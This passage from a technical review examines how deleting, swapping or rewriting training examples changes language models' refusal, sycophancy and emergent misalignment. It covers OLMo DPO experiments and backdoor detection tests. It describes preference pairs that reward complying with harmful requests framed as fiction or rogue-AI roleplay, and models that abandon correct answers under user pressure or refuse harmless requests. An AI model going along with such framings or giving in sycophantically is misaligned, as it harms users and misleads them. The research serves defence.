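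To test addition, a researcher starts with a dataset that does not produce the behavior, such as the original data after filtering, and adds some of the top-ranked examples. Other runs add the same number of random examples. Restoring everything the filter removed would recreate the original dataset, so the informative runs restore only some of the removed examples. Li and colleagues ran a very short version of this experiment in the *LoRIF* tests, using a single extra training step.

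### Why swapping is stronger than deletion

The DPO loss shows how much more a swap changes than a deletion. Let $h=\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The original pair pushes $h$ up with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. Deleting the pair removes this push, while swapping the responses also adds a downward push of $\beta\,\sigma(\beta h)$:

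$$\text{deletion: }\ \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\qquad\qquad \text{swap: }\ \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)+\beta\,\sigma(\beta h)=\beta$$

At the first training step $h$ is zero, so swapping changes the push twice as much as deletion does. In the earlier example, where $\beta h$ had reached 1, the weight on the original pair had fallen to 0.27, so the ratio would be almost four. If the model had learned the preference so well that the weight was only 0.05, the ratio would be 20. These ratios describe one step from the same model, and over a full run the models also diverge.

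Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair can have a large effect even if the original pair contributed almost nothing to the behavior. Suppose that deleting 1,000 pairs leaves compliance with harmful requests unchanged, but swapping them reduces it. This shows that the swapped pairs can teach the model to refuse, but not that the original pairs taught it to comply, because swapping also adds 1,000 examples that favor refusal. Only deletion estimates what the model would have done without the pairs.

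Image classifiers show a similar difference. Ilyas and colleagues found that, for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could flip the model's prediction by mislabeling 35 chosen training images, whereas flipping it by removing images took up to 250. They point out that consistent wrong labels give the model a much stronger signal than missing images do.

An SFT example has no rejected response to swap, but a researcher can rewrite its response. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares several changes to the same 1,600 examples in a 64,000-example SFT run that follows the OLMo 2 1B recipe. The researchers deleted the examples, doubled their weight in the loss, or replaced their responses with either refusals or compliant answers. Because the examples stay the same, any difference in results comes from the type of change. Deleting examples or doubling their weight changes how strongly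 the original response counts, while rewriting gives the model a different response to learn.

Deleting a whole source is often easier for a developer, who only has to drop one dataset from the mixture. But the source also contains examples unrelated to the behavior, and losing them may harm the model's other abilities. A researcher can test whether the scores do more than identify the source by comparing the effect of deleting the source's top-ranked examples with the effect of deleting the same number of its examples at random. Goodfire's researchers used both swapping and source removal on OLMo 2.

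### The bad-advice experiments

Paulo and colleagues combined several of these tests in their experiments on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They started from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, whose answers the judge rated as aligned over 95% of the time, and trained it for one pass with LoRA. They did 12 runs on each filtered dataset, one for each combination of four initialization seeds and three data orders.

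Removing a fifth of the data, or 1,180 examples, gave these results:

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | almost unchanged |
| Most influential fifth, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, by WildGuard | about 47% |

If every example contributed equally and the effects added up, removing a random fifth would have lowered the rate to about 36%. Since the rate barely changed, it must depend less on the amount of bad advice than on which examples remain. The scores predicted the effect of removing examples from either end of the ranking, and removing the least influential examples had the larger effect.

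Training only on the least influential fifth of the examples still produced a misaligned model, although removing that fifth from the full dataset increased misalignment. One of the most influential examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommends a beginner's course to an engineer who wanted advanced training. Mild examples like the second may teach the model to give bad advice while keeping it from learning to give more extreme bad advice, which could explain both results.

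Part of the difference may also come from how well the model learned the task. It gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time after training on only the least influential fifth of the data, compared with about 95% after training on all of it.

The misalignment rate varied much more with small selections. With 5% of the data, it ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which examples the researchers kept. Even a random 5% gave a slightly higher rate than the full dataset.

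Paulo and colleagues also tested whether the scores correctly order the examples between the two extremes, since the dataset might contain a few very harmful examples, a few that counteract them, and a large middle group that all have the same effect. They sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a separate model on each. Misalignment generally rose with the scores, with some exceptions between neighboring groups. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. WildGuard's ratings also produced a gradient, but usually a shallower one. Because each model trained on only one tenth, these runs test how strongly the examples promote misalignment by themselves, which can differ from the effect of deleting them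 from the full set.

The researchers repeated examples so that every model trained for as many steps as on the full data. The gap between removing the most and least influential examples stayed about the same, so shorter training does not explain the removal results. Two other datasets, of bad automotive and educational advice, showed the same pattern. Gradient cosine similarity, which takes much less compute than EK-FAC, did almost as well. Ranking examples by length or by training loss predicted little or nothing.

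Paulo and colleagues also looked for a property that people could recognize in the examples and that would explain the influence scores. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Selecting examples by a language model's ratings of these properties changed misalignment less than selecting by influence.

Scores computed on one model worked less well on another. Filtering OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B usually produced a smaller gap between removing the most and least influential examples than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Filtering data for the Qwen 3 and Llama models gave a similar result. Scores from different seeds of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice, and some were negative for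 career and educational advice. Scores did not consistently agree more within a model family than across families.

The experiments give good evidence that the scores contain causal information, but a model retrained without a fifth of the data still misbehaved about 40% of the time. Every training example was also harmful by design, whereas in ordinary post-training data a method has to find the examples that matter among hundreds of thousands that are mostly unrelated to the behavior.

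### Detecting bad examples and finding the ones that matter

In the mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard detected the bad advice better than EK-FAC did (AUC 0.9998 against 0.9171). However, removing the fifth of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful.

All of the examples in WildGuard's top fifth were bad advice, as were about 96% of those in EK-FAC's. Since half of the dataset was bad advice, removing the top fifth deleted 40% of the bad examples for WildGuard and about 38% for EK-FAC. EK-FAC evidently removed examples with stronger effects, which more than made up for the smaller number. The AUC doesn't capture this because it counts every bad example equally. It also counts mistakes in the middle of the ranking, which don't affect what is removed.

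The advantage over WildGuard was small here, because a filter that removes only the bad advice from a mixture already achieves most of the effect. The advantage was clearer when all the examples were bad and the methods had to rank them by how much harm they caused. A detection score is therefore most useful when the harmful examples have similar effects, and it can mislead when their effects differ widely. In the ScienceQA backdoor, for instance, an imperfect ranking was enough to remove the behavior.

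Detection and removal tests can also rank methods differently. Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them wrong labels, so that the pattern triggered a wrong prediction. They measured what share of the 50 relevant images each method placed in its top 50. Activation similarity found 98.5%, EK-FAC 5.8% and TRAK 0.9%, about the same as a random ranking. But TRAK did better than activation similarity in the removal test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

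TRAK's poor detection doesn't contradict its success at removal, because the two tests used different test images and Tailor and colleagues did not delete the backdoor examples and retrain. How well a method finds planted examples is therefore weak evidence of how well it will find the causes of ordinary behavior. Planted controls in chat data, such as the one with risky financial advice, have the same limitation if researchers report only how many planted examples a method found.

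### When removal and the LDS disagree

The result of removing the top $k$ examples depends only on which examples are in that group, not on the order of examples within or outside it. The LDS uses every score, so it can be low even when the top examples are correct.

Conversely, scores can predict the results of training on random subsets well but be a poor guide to which examples to remove. If 25 examples produce a behavior, a random half of a large dataset leaves out all of them only about once in 33 million draws, so an LDS test would almost certainly never include the case that targeted removal creates. If any ten of those examples were enough to produce the full behavior, models trained on most random halves would still show it, while deleting all 25 would eliminate it.

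Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term to the influence formula to account for such overlap. Their estimate of the effect of removing a group $S$ from $N$ examples is

$$\hat{\mathcal I}(S)=\frac1N\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S$$

where $f$ is a loss to be explained, such as the loss on a sycophantic response. The vector $u_S$ adds up the examples' estimated effects on the parameters, and $H_f$ contains the second derivatives of $f$. The first term is the usual sum of scores. For a group of near-identical examples, it grows with the size of the group, while the second grows with the square of the size.

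Suppose that removing one such example raises the loss by 0.011, of which 0.010 comes from the first term and 0.001 from the second. Adding up the effects of 20 single removals predicts a rise of 0.22, but the formula gives 0.20 plus 0.40, or 0.60. Removing a group of similar examples can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate scores, and a ranking by those scores may place all of them too low.

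On six combinations of datasets and small models, this estimate tracked the measured effects of removing groups of examples substantially better than the usual sum did. Heo and colleagues also used it to choose instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B, and it gave the best results on five of seven tasks. Selecting by ordinary influence scores did worse there than selecting at random, and the top-scored examples tended to repeat one another.

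Another remedy is to recompute the scores during removal. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that scoring each example once and deleting the top $k$ can miss the group of $k$ examples with the largest combined effect. In its experiments, updating the scores after each deletion consistently helped. For an assistant, a practical version would be to delete examples in a few large batches, retraining and rescoring after each batch. This would remove some of the redundancy, but each batch would add at least one training run and another pass over the data.

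Seed noise lowers an LDS, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* corrects for this by estimating the noise from as few as two runs per subset. A removal test needs no such correction, because noise makes the average difference less certain but not systematically smaller.

Bae and colleagues compared the same methods by LDS and by removing top-ranked examples, and on CIFAR-10 a different method did best in each test. Their own method, SOURCE, follows the effect of an example through several segments of training. When they averaged scores over ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 image classification. But in the CIFAR-10 removal test, removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by any other method.

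The tests can also agree closely. The CIFAR-10 datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues, fitted only to random halves of the data, predicted the effects of targeted removals of 10 to 1,280 images, selected in five different ways, with a rank correlation of 0.98. That accuracy required hundreds of thousands of training runs, though, and the outcome was a classifier's margin on a single image. Heidari and colleagues use models that allow for interactions between groups of examples. They measure errors in predicted removal effects separately from the LDS because doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other.

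## Results for refusal

Researchers have both strengthened and weakened refusal by removing selected training examples. Goodfire's Xiao and Aranguri deleted preference pairs that seemed to teach OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests, and the retrained model complied less often. Rosser and Lee made OLMo 3 7B refuse less often by retraining it without SFT examples that seemed to teach refusal. The same approach didn't work reliably on the six other behaviors they tried, so refusal may be unusually easy to trace to particular examples.

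### How the probe ranks preference pairs

The loss of refusal in OLMo 2 7B appears when a harmful request comes with an instruction about length, tone or format. To build a test set, Xiao and Aranguri searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, for prompts with such an instruction. They then used GPT-5-mini to pick out those whose underlying request was harmful, and tested 120 of them. All 120 have a narrow format, but harmful responses also jumped after DPO on a separate set of more natural prompts.

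They built the probe from different prompts, written by the model Grok 4. Out of 8,000, they kept the 150 on which only the DPO model with the formatting instruction produced a harmful response. The other three responses, from the SFT model with and without the instruction and from the DPO model without it, had to get a toxicity score of zero. This filter separates the new behavior from harmful compliance that was already present before DPO.

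In symbols, the probe $v$, a training pair's matching vector $d_i$ and the pair's cosine score $s_i$ are:

$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\left[\bar a\big(y_j^{\mathrm{DPO}}\big)-\bar a\big(y_j^{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)\right],\qquad d_i=\bar a(y_{w,i})-\bar a(y_{l,i}),\qquad s_i=\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

$\bar a(y)$ is the average activation over response $y$ at layer 20 of the SFT checkpoint. The same checkpoint processes all the responses, including those the DPO model wrote, so $v$ captures a difference between texts rather than between the internals of two models. The score is high when a pair's chosen response differs from its rejected response in the same way that the new compliance differs from the old refusal.

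Xiao and Aranguri also added the vector $v$ to the SFT model's activations to check that it could produce the behavior. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, while its responses to plain harmful requests hardly changed. The vector therefore represents the conditional behavior, not just a general willingness to write harmful text.

The five highest-scoring pairs scored 0.57 to 0.59. Their prompts asked for crude or sexual comedy about real people or fictional characters, or for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In each pair, the chosen response complied and the rejected one declined. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, which scored −0.57 to −0.63, the chosen response declined and the rejected one complied. One of these prompts asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

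Xiao and Aranguri grouped test prompts and preference pairs by similarity and found two clusters of pairs related to harmful requests, one favoring compliance and the other favoring refusal. The model became more compliant despite the second cluster. Deleting pairs from the first cluster shifts the balance toward refusal but leaves harmful requests in the training data.

### Filtering, swapping and dropping source models

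Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO after removing different numbers of top-ranked pairs, up to 30,000 (about 8% of the data). They compared the probe's ranking with those from the gradient method LESS and the GPT-5-mini judge, and with random removal. They also tried swapping the chosen and rejected responses, and dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four source models. The table shows the largest reduction from each kind of change, compared with a model retrained on the unmodified data.

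| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 30,000 pairs ranked by the probe | 63% | 37% |
| Swap the responses in the pairs ranked highest by the probe | 78% | 22% |
| Drop pairs involving four source models | 84% | 16% |

Removing pairs by any of the three rankings reduced harmful responses. The probe reduced them most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the judge and the gradient method both did better than the probe at the smallest removal size. The probe may not be the best choice if only a few hundred or a few thousand pairs can be removed.

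The judge, GPT-5-mini, also graded the retrained models' responses, so if its standard for harm was unusual, that should have helped its own ranking. The probe still did better at 30,000 pairs. In another version of the ranking, the judge also scored how well each response followed instructions, to account for the role of formatting, but this made no significant difference. The gradient method's result is harder to generalize because it comes from one adaptation of LESS that trained its add-on weights on only 5% of the pairs.

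Swapping reduced harmful responses more than removal did, as the DPO loss would predict, so the 78% fall overstates what the original pairs contributed.

To choose which source models to drop, Xiao and Aranguri looked at the 20 models that had written the responses. For each one, they calculated the percentage of its chosen responses that were in a ranking's top 3,000 pairs, then dropped the four models with the highest percentages. They did this with four rankings, each of which picked a different set of four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity:

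$$s_i^{\max}=\max_{j}\ \cos\big(d_i,\ v_j\big)$$

This variant can find a pair that closely matches one instance of the behavior, even if it doesn't match the average.

The 84% fall probably required removing far more data than the 63% fall did. If all 20 models had supplied equal numbers of responses, the chance that a pair contained at least one response from the four dropped models would be

$$1-\frac{16}{20}\times\frac{15}{19}\approx 0.37$$

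That would be about 140,000 of the 378,000 pairs, so dropping source models was more effective overall but probably less so per pair removed. The result also doesn't show that the four models wrote worse responses in general, since they were ranked only by how often their chosen responses matched one behavior.

The side effects were small. Removing pairs did not noticeably change performance on grade-school mathematics or instruction-following, and dropping the four source models did not significantly change the mathematics score. Swapping responses lowered the mathematics score slightly, and the drop grew with the number of swapped pairs. The main text reports no harm to results on XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, but the appendix reports that both removal and swapping slightly increased these refusals. Some of the fall in harmful compliance may therefore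 come from the model refusing slightly more requests of all kinds.

The main uncertainty is seed noise, because Xiao and Aranguri don't state how many seeds they used for each condition. If the full-data model gave harmful responses 30% of the time, a 63% fall would be 19 points, far more than the typical 2 or 3 point difference between runs. The overall effect is therefore likely to be real, but the differences between ranking methods are less certain, especially at the smallest removal size. Xiao and Aranguri also tested the retrained models with more varied formatting instructions, on only 10 prompts, and found the same general pattern.

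### The same problem in newer models

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a follow-up from the same company, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found that DPO also weakened refusal in newer and larger models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B with OLMo 3's preference data, and Tülu 3 70B with Tülu 3's. They used a simpler probe. For each model, they found the direction in its activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then used it to score how strongly each response expressed refusal. They ranked pairs by the rejected response's score minus the chosen response's, deleted the top 5%, and repeated DPO.

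| Model | Harmful responses before DPO | After DPO on all pairs | After DPO without the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

These are average rates over several safety benchmarks. Filtering removed the whole increase in every model, and in three it brought the rate well below the level before DPO. For OLMo 3 7B, DPO had raised the rate by 1.2 points, but filtering lowered it by 7.4. This is probably because the remaining data still contained pairs favoring refusal, so with many of the opposing pairs gone, DPO would train the model to refuse more than it had before.

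This makes it harder to interpret a fall in the refusal rate as a share of the original increase, as suggested earlier for sycophancy. By that measure, filtering explains about 100% of the increase for Llama 3.1 8B and more than 600% for OLMo 3 7B. When some pairs raise the refusal rate and others lower it, the increase is a small difference between two larger effects, so deleting pairs from one side can change the rate by much more than the original increase.

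Filtering changed each model's average accuracy on general ability benchmarks by one point or less. It lowered compliance with harmless requests by 2.4 to 4.8 points, but compliance was still higher than before DPO, when the models complied with 88% to 90% of those requests. On harmful requests, the filtered models did as well as or better than the pre-DPO models.

Bhalla and colleagues don't compare these results with random removal. Removing a random 5% would barely change the mixture of pairs, so it probably wouldn't lower the rate by 6 to 15 points, but the comparison would better show how much the ranking contributed. For the two smaller models, they also tried removing 1% and 3% and reported the best setting, which may slightly exaggerate the benefit.

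Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, gives examples of the pairs involved. Many present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find someone who can supply a substance discreetly. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected response refuses. A model trained with DPO on the full dataset tried to help with a request about illegally modifying a gun, framed as research for a thriller, while the model trained on the filtered data refused.

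Removing pairs was less successful for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. In these pairs, the chosen response is the story and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Bhalla and colleagues deleted pairs by searching for relevant words, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to comply with requests for such stories. They found a substantially larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data, which their filter had not removed.

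Changing the DPO loss instead of the data reduced harmful responses further. With an added term that favored refusal according to the same scores, the 70B model's harmful-response rate fell to 0.3%, but its compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 97.6% to 85.6%. Like swapping responses, changing the loss can push a model toward refusal more strongly than deletion can, so it doesn't measure what the original pairs contributed.

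The follow-up supports the original finding, although the same company ran it and used a different ranking. It depended on public data and checkpoints. Leon Bergen, one of its main contributors, told Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, that the researchers could change one part of training and compare the result with the official checkpoints. No one appears to have independently replicated either the original OLMo 2 experiment or the one by Rosser and Lee yet.

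### Seven behaviors in a shortened SFT run

Rosser and Lee asked whether SFT examples could be traced and removed in the same way. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that focuses on math, code, instruction-following and reasoning. They trained rank-64 LoRA weights on their sample of 25,000 SFT examples. They chose seven behaviors that differed between the mid-trained model and the released SFT model, and wrote 100 test questions for each.

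They scored the examples in four ways. The first used a probe that separated synthetic responses with a behavior from those without it. The second used activations to find examples on which SFT had shifted the model in the same direction as on the test questions. The third was EK-FAC, and the fourth was a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which they told to ignore each example's topic and look for response patterns that could indirectly encourage the behavior. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, trained new LoRA weights, and compared the results with those from removing the same number at random.

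In a separate test, they trained on only the coding problems from the SFT data. The table shows the results of both tests.

| Behavior | Removal of top-ranked examples | After training on coding problems only |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user | Lowered the behavior more than random removal | Did not increase |
| Telling users their feelings are valid | No reliable advantage over random removal | Appeared, less strongly |
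| Using bold and other structured formatting | No reliable advantage | Appeared, less strongly |
| Presenting both sides of an issue | No reliable advantage | Appeared |
| Referring to ethical frameworks | No reliable advantage | Appeared |
| Giving politically liberal answers | No reliable advantage | Appeared |
| Giving answers favorable to China's government | No reliable advantage | Appeared |

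Removing the examples reduced references to ethical frameworks in one run, but that was the run in which training had failed to turn the base model into a proper assistant.

The most surprising failure was that removing 10% of the data did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or 50 out of 25,000, combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", so the 2,500 removed examples could have included all of them.

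Rosser and Lee could find every instance of bold formatting by searching for the symbols that mark it, so they didn't need an attribution method. They deleted those symbols from the training data and kept the rest of each example, but the share of responses with bold text did not fall. To test presenting both sides, they removed examples in stages according to the judge's ranking. The behavior became less common as the data shrank, but it declined just as fast when they removed examples at random.

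Rosser and Lee suspected that mid-training had already taught many of these behaviors, so they repeated the removals for two of them, presenting both sides and validating feelings, starting from a checkpoint from before mid-training. This checkpoint needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Targeted removal worked somewhat better than it had from the mid-trained model, especially for validating feelings at the 10% size, but still had less effect than they expected.

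### Why refusal was the exception

Three other tests support the idea that refusal in this model depended on particular SFT examples. In the coding-only run, which included no ordinary chat data, the refusal rate did not rise. When Rosser and Lee then added back the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, refusal returned, at a higher rate than in the model trained without the top 10%.

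The return of refusal shows that the added examples can produce the behavior in a model that lacks it. But the experiment doesn't establish that the top-ranked examples increase refusal more than others would, because ordinary chat examples might also have increased it. Adding an equal number of random examples to the coding data would test this.

In the remaining test, Rosser and Lee began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", an opening it often used itself, to nudge it toward acting as an assistant without further training. For every behavior except refusal, this moved the model's results toward those of the tuned model, and for some it closed the whole gap. They inferred that SFT had taught refusal, but that for most of the other behaviors it had mainly made the model act as an assistant more consistently.

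This would explain why most of the other behaviors persisted after the top-ranked examples were removed, but it doesn't explain all the results. The model also seemed to learn to validate feelings during SFT, yet removing the top-ranked examples did not reduce that behavior. A behavior can therefore depend on SFT without depending on examples that these methods can find.

Refusals may be easier to find than politically liberal answers because they usually have a recognizable form. This helps both a judge that reads the text and a probe trained on examples of refusal, which were the two most effective methods for refusal in the experiment. A politically liberal answer has no fixed wording and can appear in response to many kinds of question.

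### The planted control

Rosser and Lee tested their methods on the mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations described earlier. Each method removed 6,000 examples, half of the data. The retrained models gave 100 responses to each of eight questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each response was misaligned.

| Removal | Financial-advice examples removed | Financial-advice examples left | Misaligned responses |
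|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| All financial advice | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

Removing the examples the judge found worked almost as well as deleting the entire source of bad advice. Zero in 800 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, so the 163 examples left in the data may still have had a small effect. This control shows that the judge and the probe can find examples of a well-defined harmful type and that removing those examples can prevent the behavior.

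EK-FAC removed about 190 more financial-advice examples than the activation method, but left twice as much misalignment. The activation method may have removed examples with stronger effects. The difference could also be seed noise, because runs trained on narrow harmful data can vary considerably. The 800 responses also came from eight questions, so they are less informative than responses to 800 different questions.

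The control was much easier than the main experiment because half of its examples came from the harmful source and differed clearly from the other half in topic and quality. In the main experiment, the methods had to find examples relevant to a behavior among 25,000 SFT responses on all kinds of subjects. Success in the control shows that the procedure wasn't completely broken, but it doesn't show that the methods could find the causes of a behavior such as presenting both sides. A harder control would plant a small number of examples that affect a common assistant behavior but don't differ obviously from the other examples in topic.

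The small evaluations also limit what the main experiment can detect. If a behavior appears in half of 100 responses, the standard error for one model is 5 percentage points, and the 95% margin for a difference between two models is about 14 points. Seed noise adds to the uncertainty, and Rosser and Lee don't state how many runs they made for each condition. They could easily have missed a removal that reduced one of the six behaviors by 5 or 10 points.

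Seven behaviors, four methods and two removal sizes allow up to 56 comparisons, so about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The refusal result is more convincing than a single significant comparison because refusal fell with more than one method, and the coding-only and add-back tests also support it.

The shortened training run also makes the result harder to apply to the released model, which was trained on about a hundred times as many examples. Removing a similar percentage from the full dataset might leave enough refusals to teach the behavior. Repeating only the refusal experiment on the full dataset would be a useful next step and require far fewer runs than repeating all seven.

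### Retraining with a symbolic model of refusal

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* also includes retraining runs, but they test something different from the removals above. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. It selects 75 features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from those features:

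$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

$X$ contains the feature activations for each prompt, $Y$ contains the log-probabilities, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights. The weights $W$ are the "symbolic policy". To score an SFT example, the method takes one training step on it, estimates the resulting change $\Delta W$, and computes $\langle \Delta W, W\rangle$. A positive score means the example strengthens the existing policy.

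The formula describes the model's decisions only weakly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0% of the time. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. An example could affect refusal in ways that these 75 features don't capture.

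For the retraining test, the researchers tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. They looked for examples whose largest effects were on features unrelated to their content. For example, one refusal of a sexual question mainly strengthened the link between refusal and ordinary requests for information. They removed such examples, either by an automatic rule or after human review, and retrained the model. The counts in this table are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

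| Model | Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | Harmless requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 74 | 4 |
| Tuned on all 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Tuned after automatic removal | 96 | 36 |
| Tuned after reviewed removal | 96 | 28 |

Tuning on all 200 examples made the model refuse far too many harmless requests. Reviewed removal reduced these refusals from 38 to 28, and the model still refused almost as many harmful requests. Automatic removal reduced refusals of harmless requests only to 36.

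These results come from a single seed, with no control run in which examples were removed at random. Removing examples also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers in the training data. If most of the deleted examples were refusals, deleting other refusals at random might have reduced over-refusal just as much. The prompts used to select examples overlapped with those used for evaluation. The paper acknowledges these problems and describes the experiment as preliminary.

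The experiment tests whether removing examples with unintended effects makes refusal more precise. Even with better controls, it would not show that the highest-scoring examples cause refusal. To validate the scores, the researchers could remove the examples that most strengthen the policy, retrain, and check whether refusal falls further than it does after removing random examples.

### When deletion has almost no effect

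*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports a case in which deleting influential examples hardly changed refusal. Its researchers used EK-FAC to rank OLMo 2 7B's SFT examples by their predicted effect on refusal and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They either deleted one of these groups or rewrote its responses, then repeated SFT. The table gives scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests, where higher means safer.

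| Change to the SFT data | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 84.1% |
| Delete examples predicted to support refusal | 78.4% | 82.5% |
| Delete examples predicted to weaken refusal | 78.4% | 82.5% |
| Delete random examples | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| Rewrite supporting examples to comply | 33.4% | 41.6% |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 34.6% | 63.1% |

Deleting examples from opposite ends of the ranking gave the same scores, so on these benchmarks the ranking did not predict the effect of deletion. Both deletions also did slightly less damage than random deletion, although the differences are small enough to be noise.

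Rewriting the same examples had a very large effect, so 2.5% of the data is enough to undermine refusal when the new responses directly contradict it. The choice of examples mattered for HarmBench but hardly at all for WildJailbreak, where rewriting random examples did almost as much damage. Rewriting supporting examples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score to 88.0%, but the score on XSTest fell from 51.6% to 25.2% as the model refused many more harmless requests.

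The failed deletion seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee's result, but they removed a share of the data four to ten times larger. They also found probes and judges most effective for refusal, and EK-FAC barely beat random removal in their planted control. Many examples in a full SFT dataset may teach a model to refuse, and deleting 2.5% of the data could leave plenty of them. A larger deletion using a judge's ranking would show whether the amount removed or the attribution method caused the null result.

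The strongest evidence that particular examples change refusal therefore comes from DPO, where deleting a small share of the pairs had large effects in several models. But the deleted pairs don't account for all harmful compliance, since 37% of the harmful responses remained after Xiao and Aranguri deleted their top 30,000 pairs. The rest may come partly from relevant pairs that the probe ranked too low, and partly from pairs unrelated to harm that train the model to follow formatting instructions more closely. Deleting a group of these formatting pairs as well, and comparing the result with deleting the harmful pairs alone, would test the second explanation.

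## Results for sycophancy

Removing top-ranked preference pairs reduced harmful compliance in several models but did not reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B. During preference tuning, the share of correct answers that this model abandons when a user objects rises from 12.5% to 31.6%. Blank and colleagues ranked the 259,786 preference pairs with a probe like the one that had worked for refusal, deleted up to 60,000 of them and repeated DPO. The retrained models were about as sycophantic as the original. Changing which models had written the responses did change the rate a great deal.

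### No visible cause in the pairs

The preference data contain almost no conversations that resemble the test, so the model probably did not learn to give in from such conversations. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. Blank and colleagues searched these pairs for phrases in which a user corrects the assistant and found 257 candidates, of which a language model classified 11 as being about facts. In those 11, both responses do what the user asks, and the chosen one is just better written.

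Judged by their visible content, the chosen and rejected responses should teach a model to correct mistaken users, not to agree in general. The model Sonnet 5 scored how strongly each response endorsed the user's stated view, without labels showing which response was chosen. Chosen and rejected responses agreed with users about equally often (5.9% and 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed the user's view, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the view was false and 87.3% of the time if the view was true.

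### Two rankings that did not help

Blank and colleagues built their probe from the difference between the DPO and SFT models' average activations on the sycophancy test itself. They scored the pairs against this probe as in the refusal experiments. Deleting 60,000 pairs removes 23% of the dataset, about three times the share whose deletion reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 by 63%.

Their second ranking came from logit-linear selection (LLS), a method for finding ordinary-looking pairs that together push a model toward a chosen behavior. It starts with a system prompt $s$ that produces the behavior and measures how much the prompt changes the probability of each response:

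$$w=\frac{\delta_s(y_w)-\delta_s(y_l)}{\ell_w+\ell_l},\qquad \delta_s(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x,s)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The weight $w$ is high when the prompt makes the model favor the chosen response $y_w$ over the rejected response $y_l$. The lengths of the two responses in tokens are $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$. The numerator has the same form as the difference inside the DPO loss, with the prompted model in place of the trained one. Training on high-weight pairs should therefore make a model act as if it had received the prompt, which here was the one telling the model that it yields to social pressure.

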